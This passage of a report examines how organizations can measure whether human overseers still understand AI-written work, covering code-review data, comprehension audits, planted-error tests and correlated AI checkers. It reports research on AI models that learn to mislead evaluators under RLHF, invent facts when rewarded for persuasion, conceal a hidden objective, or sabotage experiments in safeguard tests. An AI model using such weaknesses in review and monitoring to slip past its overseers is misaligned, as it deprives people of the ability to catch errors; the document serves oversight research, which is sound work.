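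The defect rate, broken down by level of review, is probably the most informative of the four. A company would take random samples of AI-written code, data analyses and training logs, then record who reviewed each one, what defects people found, how serious they were and when they were found. The timing matters because a total count can make review look harmful. Suppose people review 100 analyses and leave another 100 unreviewed, and ten in each group are faulty. Reviewers find six of their ten, and two of the other four surface later. Five of the ten faulty unreviewed analyses also surface later. The company has now recorded eight defects in the reviewed work and five in the rest. If it counts only the defects that surfaced later, the reviewed work has two and the rest has five.

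Even then, the comparison will be misleading if managers send the riskiest work to reviewers. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

Chan and colleagues list only three of their 14 metrics as evidence of oversight capacity. One is headcount, and another is a staff survey that can include questions about how much AI helps with oversight. For the third, researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and record how often the company's safeguards catch it. This is similar to planting an error, but automated monitors could score well without any help from people. None of the three metrics shows whether a particular person understands the work they approve.

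Many of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so a company may have few options left by the time they look alarming. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, might define the categories differently, and could understate automation for fear of regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations corroborate the results.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

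Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures of this kind. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reports on staff productivity, AI's role in its research, the resources it uses, and its ability to oversee and intervene in what AI agents do. OpenAI reports on productivity, the pace of experiments and how its researchers use coding agents. For tasks of different lengths, it also reports how often agents succeed and how often a person has to intervene.

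None of these figures measures whether staff understand the work, and neither company has proposed a level at which any of them would trigger a limit on automation. The intervention rate comes closest to measuring this understanding, but a researcher might step in either because she read the code and saw a mistake or because the program crashed.

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. A person can supervise, correct and approve work without being able to explain the result. Both companies hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its auditors check that management processes exist, the same kind of compliance test the Energy Department's assessors relied on.

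### What code review records show

More data exist on code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a program and can comment on individual lines. Bodkin and colleagues studied the public projects of 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The table shows changes the projects accepted. The last two rows are calculated from the study's totals.

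| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Compared with early 2024 | 100% | 46% | 36% |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

People still reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line as before. The rate was even lower for AI-assisted changes. A count of completed reviews would not have shown this drop in comments.

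However, the fall is partly due to longer changes. The average reviewed change without detected AI grew by about 65%, so comments per change fell by only a quarter. The extra lines may need little reading if they are in automatically generated files, which the study counted. If they contain new logic, reviewers are probably looking at it less closely.

The two columns for 2026 are also harder to compare than they look, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only where it left a trace, such as a coding tool's signature in a change's history. They found traces in 17% of changes in the second quarter of 2026, but many of the others presumably contain AI-written code too. The gap in review rates may not mean much, because it disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes.

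Review fell much further for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but 20% by June 2026. The study did not establish whether the accounts used AI.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a software firm's internal data to follow 802 of its developers. The firm's chief technology officer had called for AI to double the number of changes per engineer within a year. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

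Human review did not keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

For every 100 changes the firm had made before, it now made 310. On the same scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65. So the reviewers were doing more work than before, but far more code went unreviewed. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

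The steady rate of reversals is good evidence that the code did not suddenly get much worse. It is weaker evidence that people can still check the code, because someone has to notice a problem before reversing the change that caused it. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out lower quality, since their measures miss many defects and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain.

Other studies of review records disagree about how much attention AI-written code gets. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which many AI-written changes received no review. Another, of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes received about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the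 same developer.

Neither comments nor reversals measure understanding. A reviewer who leaves five comments may have discussed only variable names. Automated reviewers may also have taken over the routine remarks that people used to make. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as clues about where to look, and warn that stable numbers are not evidence of good comprehension.

### How much do people need to understand?

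A company that wants to test understanding directly first has to decide how much is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every oversight role has a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people can still approve an AI system's work, but they can no longer judge it. The threshold requires three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for the loss of another:

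- finding faults in an answer that looks plausible
- rebuilding the reasoning behind it under time pressure
- recognizing when to stop and ask for help

The standard for checking AI work is lower than being able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer needs to know what must always be true while the program runs and how it might fail, but doesn't need to remember the language's exact syntax. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this ability without AI, for instance by asking programmers to diagnose a planted bug or doctors to review a patient's chart that contains an error.

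If people fall below the threshold, the organization can change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. Lin and colleagues also think that blame should fall on whoever had control, so if a job leaves no time to check the AI's reasoning, the managers who designed the job should answer for the errors.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually, because AI makes up for missing knowledge until something unusual happens. This is plausible, and the pilots who flew well until their instruments gave conflicting readings are a partial example, but Lin and colleagues do not measure whether there is a sharp threshold or where it lies. If competence declines gradually, a company could still use a pass mark, though it would be somewhat arbitrary, as in most professional exams.

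Lin and colleagues also describe how checks turn into box-ticking. If a program asks users to state their assumptions before it shows an answer, many will soon type the same sentence every time. They consider this a rational response to an employer that rewards speed. They recommend asking only when a case is new, uncertain or important, and fitting the question to that case.

### The comprehension audit

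Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for AI companies, called a comprehension audit. The people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors, like doctoral students defending a thesis.

The auditors need as much technical knowledge as the company's own experts. They go through an orientation like the one for new technical staff, then follow the research as it happens and choose contributions from it to examine. A contribution might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and it counts as one piece of work even if hundreds of AI agents produced it. Whoever directed the agents and accepted their results is responsible for all of it.

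Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or show warning signs, such as output tripling while review comments fall. They should choose others at random to follow trends. They study the code and records before telling the team. If the records already show that people were closely involved, the auditors may file a short report instead of holding a meeting, unless the contribution was chosen at random.

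The team then gets too little notice to learn what it should already have known. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors can require others who played a material part to attend. If the meeting doesn't take place by the deadline, the contribution goes on hold.

The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze the work or answer questions. They must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work. The required depth depends on the subject.

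| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behavior |

Only one person in the room has to be able to answer each question. That is reasonable for large projects, but it means a team can pass even if it depends on a single person for an answer. If the remaining staff want to keep building on an important system after an expert on it leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give them about two months to relearn what they need.

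The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas and comes with a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The company must then pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, so they have less reason to bluff.

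Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases that an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a program that tests many versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a test that stops early, he says the program leaves it out of the ranking. But a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished test could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every change and all the automated checks had passed.

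In the other case, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, reruns the test with different settings, gets a normal result and discards the first one. Under questioning, she admits that she can't justify leaving it out. She passes, with recommendations, because she understands what she did and sees its weakness. Bodkin and colleagues want failure to mean only a loss of understanding. That keeps the result easy to interpret, but a pass does not show that the work was sound or that the team would catch an error in someone else's work.

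STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted to its 2027 edition to come with a video in which an author explains the work. This takes much less work than an audit and covers every paper instead of a sample. But authors can rehearse the video or read from a script that AI wrote, and nobody can ask them follow-up questions. In the fictional case of the unfinished tests, the team leader's opening explanation would have been good enough for such a video.

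### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a share f of a company's contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors want a probability D of finding at least one failure. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, so n independent audits all end in a pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − D and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − D) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 10% of the work would fail an audit and the auditors want a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, they need 22 audits (ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) = 21.9, rounded up).

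This assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only 60%, the chance that an audit reports one falls from 10% to 6%, and the number of audits needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure rises to ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.94), which rounds up to 38. The table shows the number of audits needed for the same 90% chance.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits needed if auditors recognize every failure | Audits needed if they recognize 60% |
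|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 76 |
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 25% | 9 | 15 |

A company that planned for 22 audits but had these weaker auditors would have a 74% chance of finding a failure, not 90%. The formula also treats failures as independent. If most failures are in one team, 22 audits spread across other teams will miss those, so auditors should sample from every part of the company.

Finding one failure also shows little about how common failures are. One failure in 22 random audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%. Even if all 22 teams passed and the auditors made no mistakes, the rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. A small program of audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it can't reliably detect a rise in a company's failure rate from 5% to 10%.

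### Objections and the missing pilot

No AI company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, with no power to stop any work. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting orientation and setting up access. That is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on research, but few people have the skills to be auditors.

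The pilot would test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the audit works, because auditors who pass everyone will agree 100% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff were competent or the audit didn't work. The pilot could check this by including a few people who had studied a contribution only briefly and seeing whether the auditors identify them.

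The audit requires no more knowledge of a model's inner workings than experts generally have, since some critics may object that nobody can fully explain why large AI models behave as they do. This makes the audit possible to pass, but a team could pass and still have little idea whether the model it trained is safe.

Teams might also cram or recite prepared answers. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, but they can hurt honest people too. A researcher who understood an experiment in March may have forgotten the details by June, and auditors then have to rely on her notes. Auditors also have to avoid mistaking confidence for knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues would have them restate each answer to confirm it, and make allowances for anxiety, disability and people working in a second language.

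A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work at all if AI can review it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that human understanding should remain a requirement until someone shows that AI review is adequate on its own. Critics could ask for the same proof about people, since nobody has yet shown that teams that pass an oral examination catch more faults than teams that fail, and the planted-error experiments suggest that even skilled programmers miss many. The audits could still help by changing behavior. In a 1990s experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

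Keeping auditors independent may be the hardest problem in practice. There are few leading AI companies, so an auditor that offends one of them may lose much of its business or its access. Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, having an outside board oversee them and, eventually, passing a law that bars companies from choosing their own auditors.

The outside assessors who now work with Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out such audits, since both companies have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had announced this access for staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and OpenAI had announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company's commitment includes testing whether its staff understand their work.

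### The European rule on human oversight

European law comes closer to requiring understanding, but the rule doesn't apply yet. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and supply them in a way that enables overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. The article doesn't obviously cover an AI company that uses its own models to write code.

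A provider might meet much of this with a clear manual and a stop button, even if the person on duty has learned little from it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, the article also requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for police and border control.

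The EU AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment a few days before that date postponed them to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. The rules for AI built into other products will now apply from August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the part of the act that contains Article 14.

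Companies already have a duty to support their staff's "AI literacy". Such literacy is useful, but Lin and colleagues distinguish it from knowledge of the work itself.

Nobody has settled how to test compliance with Article 14. If regulators rely on experiments like those Langer and colleagues discuss, they will have to decide how often to repeat them, since a software update or a new overseer could change the result. As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the answers aren't clear enough. They warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement as compliant.

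European standards bodies are writing those standards, and the delay gives them more time. Once the standards are officially published, regulators will presume that a company that follows them complies with the corresponding parts of the act. If the standards for human oversight turn out to be checklists, a company could qualify for that presumption without anyone testing whether its overseers can catch an error.

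## Which indicators would transfer to people who check AI work?

Suppose the agency with the water tank gives its stress calculations to an AI system instead of a contractor. It can still count its engineers, run its yearly drill and plant errors, but some of these measures will no longer show whether the engineers can judge the work they approve, because an AI system differs from a contractor in several ways.

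### How AI differs from a contractor

When a contractor's analysis is too difficult for the agency's staff, somebody at the contractor understands it, and the agency can usually hire another firm to check it. When AI does the analysis, there may be nobody the agency could hire to check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI agents took over research on how to make more powerful AI safe, and argues that some of the results may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

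This matters more for fuzzy tasks than for what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success. A computer can check a formal proof, for example, even if no person follows every step, although someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Deciding what an experiment implies is a fuzzy task, because experts may disagree and nobody has a known correct answer to check against.

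AI output can also grow faster than the time people have to review it. A contractor has to hire people before it can produce much more, which gives its customer some warning that AI agents may not give. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this problem oversight saturation and warn that it can begin long before any failure gets through. They recommend setting a maximum review load for each person, and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it.

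A supplier can also replace the model behind an AI system overnight, whereas a contractor replaces its engineers a few at a time. Planted errors based on last year's mistakes may then test for faults the system no longer makes, and the new faults may not resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for hidden misbehavior and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, which could reveal the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

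Reviewers may not learn from experience when to distrust the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some got an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others got an AI that always argued for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

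Five conversations is not many, and the two-option questions were so hard that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Engineers working in their own field might do better. But a reviewer who never finds out which approvals were mistakes is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback. In another of the experiments, people relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% versus 65%).

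### When AI checks AI

Reviewers who can't keep up often turn to AI for help, but that AI may make the same mistakes as the AI whose work they are checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that AI mistakes are becoming both more alike and harder for people to detect.

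Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models from three companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to pick the better answer in 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The formula for how many independent judges a group of n judges is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors, is:

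n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, the formula gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

Suppose one AI system does 1,000 calculations for the agency and gets 80 wrong, and a second system that checks them also fails on 8%. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss about 6 of the 80 wrong calculations. With a correlation of 0.56, it would miss about 48 (1,000 × (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92)). Doing work and judging it are different tasks, so the true correlation could be higher or lower, but the agency shouldn't assume it is zero just because the two systems come from different companies.

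Using more varied models has limited benefit because checkers also need to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a group of six strong ones, which doubled the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strongest models on their own.

### When training rewards approval

Some contractors learn what a particular reviewer will let through. Human approval shapes AI models more directly, because developers train models on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model predicts will be rated highly. If raters miss some kinds of error, the training may favor answers that contain those errors.

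Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models. One answered questions about long stories, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF training barely improved the models' accuracy. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers to problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

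| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, with a scoring model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, with a general scoring model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The same students judged programs the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540. So the share of faulty programs they caught fell from about 70% to 52% even though they had lost no skill and were trying at least as hard. The trained model wrote more tangled code that still passed the simple tests the students tended to run.

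However, the size of the effect is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. The software cut the stories so short that, by an AI model's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The scoring model was never given the stories, so it couldn't recognize a right answer. Under these conditions, the model being trained had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

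Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for story questions with the general scoring model, but restored the missing text, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was learning to raise its score at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original problem did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation.

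They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, whose instructions the software had cut off about a third of the time. Wen and colleagues told them the information was limited on purpose, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the training as standard practice.

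*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a later experiment with a more extreme reward. The models earned rewards only for changing a receiver's beliefs, and training made them more persuasive but also made them invent more facts. Their rate of using false information reached 0.73 against a neutral receiver and came close to 1 against a stubborn one. These figures measure what the models wrote, not how many of the inventions a careful reviewer would catch. A developer who also rewarded accuracy would probably get a better result.

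Chandna and colleagues still think the underlying risk is plausible, and say that training on ordinary users' reactions has already had such effects in real products. Catch rates won't necessarily fall by 18 to 24 points whenever a developer trains on approval, but the experiment illustrates a problem that an agency needs to be able to recognize, in which reviewers catch fewer errors because the work has changed while their own abilities have stayed the same.

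### Losing skill and being outrun

Overseers' catch rate on everyday work can fall because they have lost skill. It can also fall when their skills are unchanged, because the AI's work has become too plentiful or too difficult for them. To tell these causes apart, the agency can test its engineers on two sets of calculations.

The first is a fixed set, so its difficulty stays the same every year. The second is a fresh sample of the AI's current work, with planted faults typical of the current system. At first, the engineers catch 80% of the faults in both. The table shows some results the agency might see three years later.

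| Catch rate on the fixed set | Catch rate on current work | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | No detectable change |
| 60% | 60% | The engineers have lost skill |
| 80% | 50% | The AI has outrun them |
| 60% | 35% | Both |

The remedies differ too. Engineers who have lost skill need practice or training. Engineers who can't keep up with the AI may need more time, better tools or smaller pieces of work to review, and the agency may have to stop using AI for work that nobody can check.

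The agency needs about 39 faults in each period to detect a fall from 80% to 50%, according to the earlier formula for planted errors. Detecting a fall to 60% would take roughly twice as many. Both sets should contain the same share of faulty calculations, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. The engineers also need the same time and access to AI on both sets. Otherwise, better software could raise the score on the fixed set and hide a loss of skill.

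As with drills, people may remember the problems in the fixed set, and recruits can lower the average without anyone losing skill. The agency can write several versions of each problem, use only some of them each year, and report recruits' scores separately.

The fresh sample can show whether the engineers are failing to keep up with the AI, but not whether the cause is the volume of work or its difficulty. To distinguish the two, Reid and colleagues suggest having reviewers examine a sample of past work with enough time and resources to establish what was wrong with it, then comparing the results with what people catch under their normal load. If the engineers catch 80% of faults when unhurried but 50% on a normal day, they need more time. If they catch 50% either way, more time won't help much, and neither will hiring more engineers like them.

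This comparison becomes unreliable if even the unhurried reviewers can't follow the work. Suppose they find 30 faults in a sample, 15 of which the engineers had caught on a normal day. The catch rate appears to be 50%, but if the sample contained 20 more faults that nobody recognized, the true rate is 30% (15 of 50). As the work gets harder, there may be more of these unrecognized faults, and the apparent catch rate could hold steady while the true one falls. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows where they are.

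A falling catch rate on current work doesn't always mean that more errors are getting through. Suppose the AI used to make 20 errors in 100 calculations, and the engineers caught 16. An improved version makes only four errors, all of them subtle, and the engineers catch two. Their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number of missed errors has also fallen, from four to two. If the agency then asks the AI for 1,000 calculations instead of 100, 20 errors get through at the same rates, five times as many as at the start. The agency therefore needs to estimate the number and seriousness of missed errors as well as the catch rate.

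### Testing the indicators

An indicator is more useful for AI work if the tester knows the right answer without relying on the AI, staff can take the test without AI help, the test shows a problem when the AI becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, and the test is hard to game. The table gives a judgment on each of the seven indicators.

| Indicator | Right answer known without the AI | Works without AI help | Registers when the AI outgrows the overseer | Hard to game | Verdict |
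|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ratios | No, they test no answers | Yes | Only growth in volume | No | A warning about workload |
| Qualification records | Yes, when staff take the exam | Yes | No, unless the exam keeps up | Partly | Weak |
| Workforce audits | No, they test no answers | Yes | Partly | Partly, if outsiders do them | Good for finding tasks nobody can check |
| Reproduction | Partly | Only for work people can do | Yes, until nobody can finish | Partly | Good for smaller pieces of work |
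| Unaided drills | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly, with supervision | Good for lost skill only |
| Planted errors | Yes | Yes | Yes, if testers can still write them | Mostly, if they stay secret | The best available |
| Comprehension audits | Partly | Yes | Yes, until the AI outgrows the auditors | Partly | Promising but untried |

Staff ratios need a different measure of workload, because an AI system has no contractor employees to count. Pages or calculations per reviewer would show the workload growing, but not whether anyone understands the work. A workforce audit is more useful for AI work than for contractors' work if the auditor asks who could tell that the AI was wrong on each task. If nobody could, testing the current staff will not fill that gap.

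Unlike staff ratios, unaided drills can show that an engineer has forgotten how joints behave. But the scores could stay at 80% even as the AI starts producing designs that no engineer understands.

Reproduction is a borderline case. When the agency's engineers build their own model of a beam, they get an answer that doesn't depend on the AI. But they will be tempted to build the model with AI, which may share the first system's errors. They also can't model everything. The share of analyses they can finish without AI should fall as the work becomes harder, which is a useful warning, but the measure gives no further warning once it reaches zero. The agency can get more from the method by reproducing one critical step of a large analysis, such as the choice of end conditions.

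When Kim and colleagues used one AI model's answers to mark other models, models more accurate than the first got marks that were too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the first model was wrong. An engineer who scores every disagreement with the AI as the AI's mistake will also mark the AI too low. As the AI improves, somebody has to investigate more of the disagreements from scratch.

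### Planted errors and comprehension audits

Planted errors would transfer best because the tester knows what the errors are, even when the rest of the work is hard to follow. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, which means they could tell good ratings from bad ones, but not reliably.

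The main difficulty in testing reviewers with planted errors is making those errors resemble the AI's own. Wen and colleagues give a small example using an automated method that measures a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at detecting planted flaws in programs, but it did little better than chance on errors their own model had picked up in training. Their training setup was unusual, and they tested an automated method rather than people, but a human reviewer who catches every planted error could also miss the AI's own.

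Testers may also lack the knowledge to write a convincing error into work they can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in research papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. The errors then become subtler as the AI improves. The first team still has to confirm that each one is an error, or it will have no reliable answer key.

Some faults are hard to see in any single report. If ten reports on the platform are all based on the assumption that the joints are clamped, each may be internally consistent, and a manager could take their agreement as strong evidence. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this because agents with the same training may make the same assumptions across a large body of research. The agency could test whether reviewers notice by planting the same false assumption in several reports and seeing whether anyone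 asks where it came from. Planting errors in single reports won't test this.

Researchers have also planted a fault in an AI system itself. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The organizers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the kind of scoring model used in RLHF, and to conceal that it was doing so. They therefore knew what the teams should find, even though nobody can fully explain how such a model works. Sheshadri and colleagues released a similar model so that others can test their own investigation methods.

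Bowkis and colleagues propose two more ways to get an answer key for difficult work. An organization can use completed research whose results are too recent to be in the AI's training data, or tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for beginners. For example, the agency's junior engineers could oversee the AI on work that its senior engineers can mark, which would give the agency an early look at what happens when the AI knows more than its overseers. This is only an approximation, because junior engineers may fail in different ways from senior engineers facing something new.

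Comprehension audits meet some of the same criteria. If an auditor asks what a program does when a test stops early, someone can run the program and find out, so the right answer doesn't depend on the AI or on the auditor's opinion. Running the program can't show whether a design decision was wise. If the AI also becomes more capable than the auditors, they may accept fluent answers they can't assess, or fail everyone they audit.

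Reid and colleagues suggest a smaller exercise that produces scores. An organization samples finished work and asks reviewers to reconstruct what the agents did, why, what evidence they used and where a person could have stepped in. It then measures how accurate the reconstruction is and how long it takes. If accuracy stays at 90% but the time rises from one hour to two, the organization has some warning before reviewers can no longer follow the work. The organization can check the reconstruction of what happened against the agents' logs. The logs are less reliable on why, because an AI system's written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its actions.

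With AI, someone also has to protect the tests from the system under review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a loop in which tired reviewers approve too easily and developers treat those approvals as evidence of success. Further training then favors confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers look even less closely. Training on the results of planted-error tests would be more dangerous than training on approvals, because those results record exactly which faults people miss. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the scores of safety monitors out of any training signal. The agency should likewise keep its test results from the AI's supplier, unless the supplier can guarantee that it won't train on them.

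Managers can also distort these measures. Mitchell and colleagues warn that once an organization sets targets for signs of good oversight, such as long review times, people may meet the targets without reviewing any better. For example, an engineer can meet a target for review time by leaving a file open for an hour without reading it.

### Should overseers be tested with AI or without it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." When an AI agent does a task and asks a person to approve each step, the person does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. The stream of routine requests also wears down their attention. This leaves them least prepared for the rare failure, when they are needed most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people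 regularly do their tasks without AI, rotate between kinds of work, and be given planted errors to catch.

Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a review and an argument, without new data. Some of its evidence is developers' own accounts of losing focus, and the direct evidence that experts lose skills after using AI is still thin, as the colonoscopy studies showed. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while the work is still under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

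Others would say that an organization should test people working with AI tools, because that is how they will do the job. Few programmers can read assembly language, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and software is no worse for it. Chan and colleagues point out that higher-level languages let developers write more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended. They offer this as an analogy for how AI might improve oversight, not as an argument against unaided tests, but it suggests that such tests could be misleading. If better software lets an engineer check ten beams an hour instead of one, it may not matter that she has forgotten how to do the arithmetic by hand.

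The analogy with compilers is limited because an AI system often has to fill in what the request left out, such as how the ends of a beam are held. A compiler rarely makes errors, and it translates code in which the programmer has already made the important decisions, so she can ignore the assembly. An engineer who gives an AI system a one-line request may not have made those decisions, so she needs to be able to recognize them in the result.

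Measurement could settle much of this dispute. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. They note that the comparison is informative about oversight only if the people review the AI's work instead of doing separate parts of the task. The agency could test all three on the same 100 planted errors. In the invented results below, the engineers accept every fault that the AI checker flags and sometimes find others.

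| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught by AI alone | 80 | 90 |
| Faults caught by engineers alone | 70 | 50 |
| Faults caught by engineers with AI | 90 | 91 |
| Faults missed by the AI that engineers with AI caught | 10 of 20 | 1 of 10 |

The aided score alone suggests that oversight improved slightly. The unaided score fell by 20 points, but a defender of aided testing could reply that nobody works unaided any more. The last row is harder to dismiss because it shows that the engineers used to catch half of the faults the AI checker missed and now catch a tenth. The ten faults the checker missed in the third year may be the hardest ones, so the agency should also compare the two years on just those ten.

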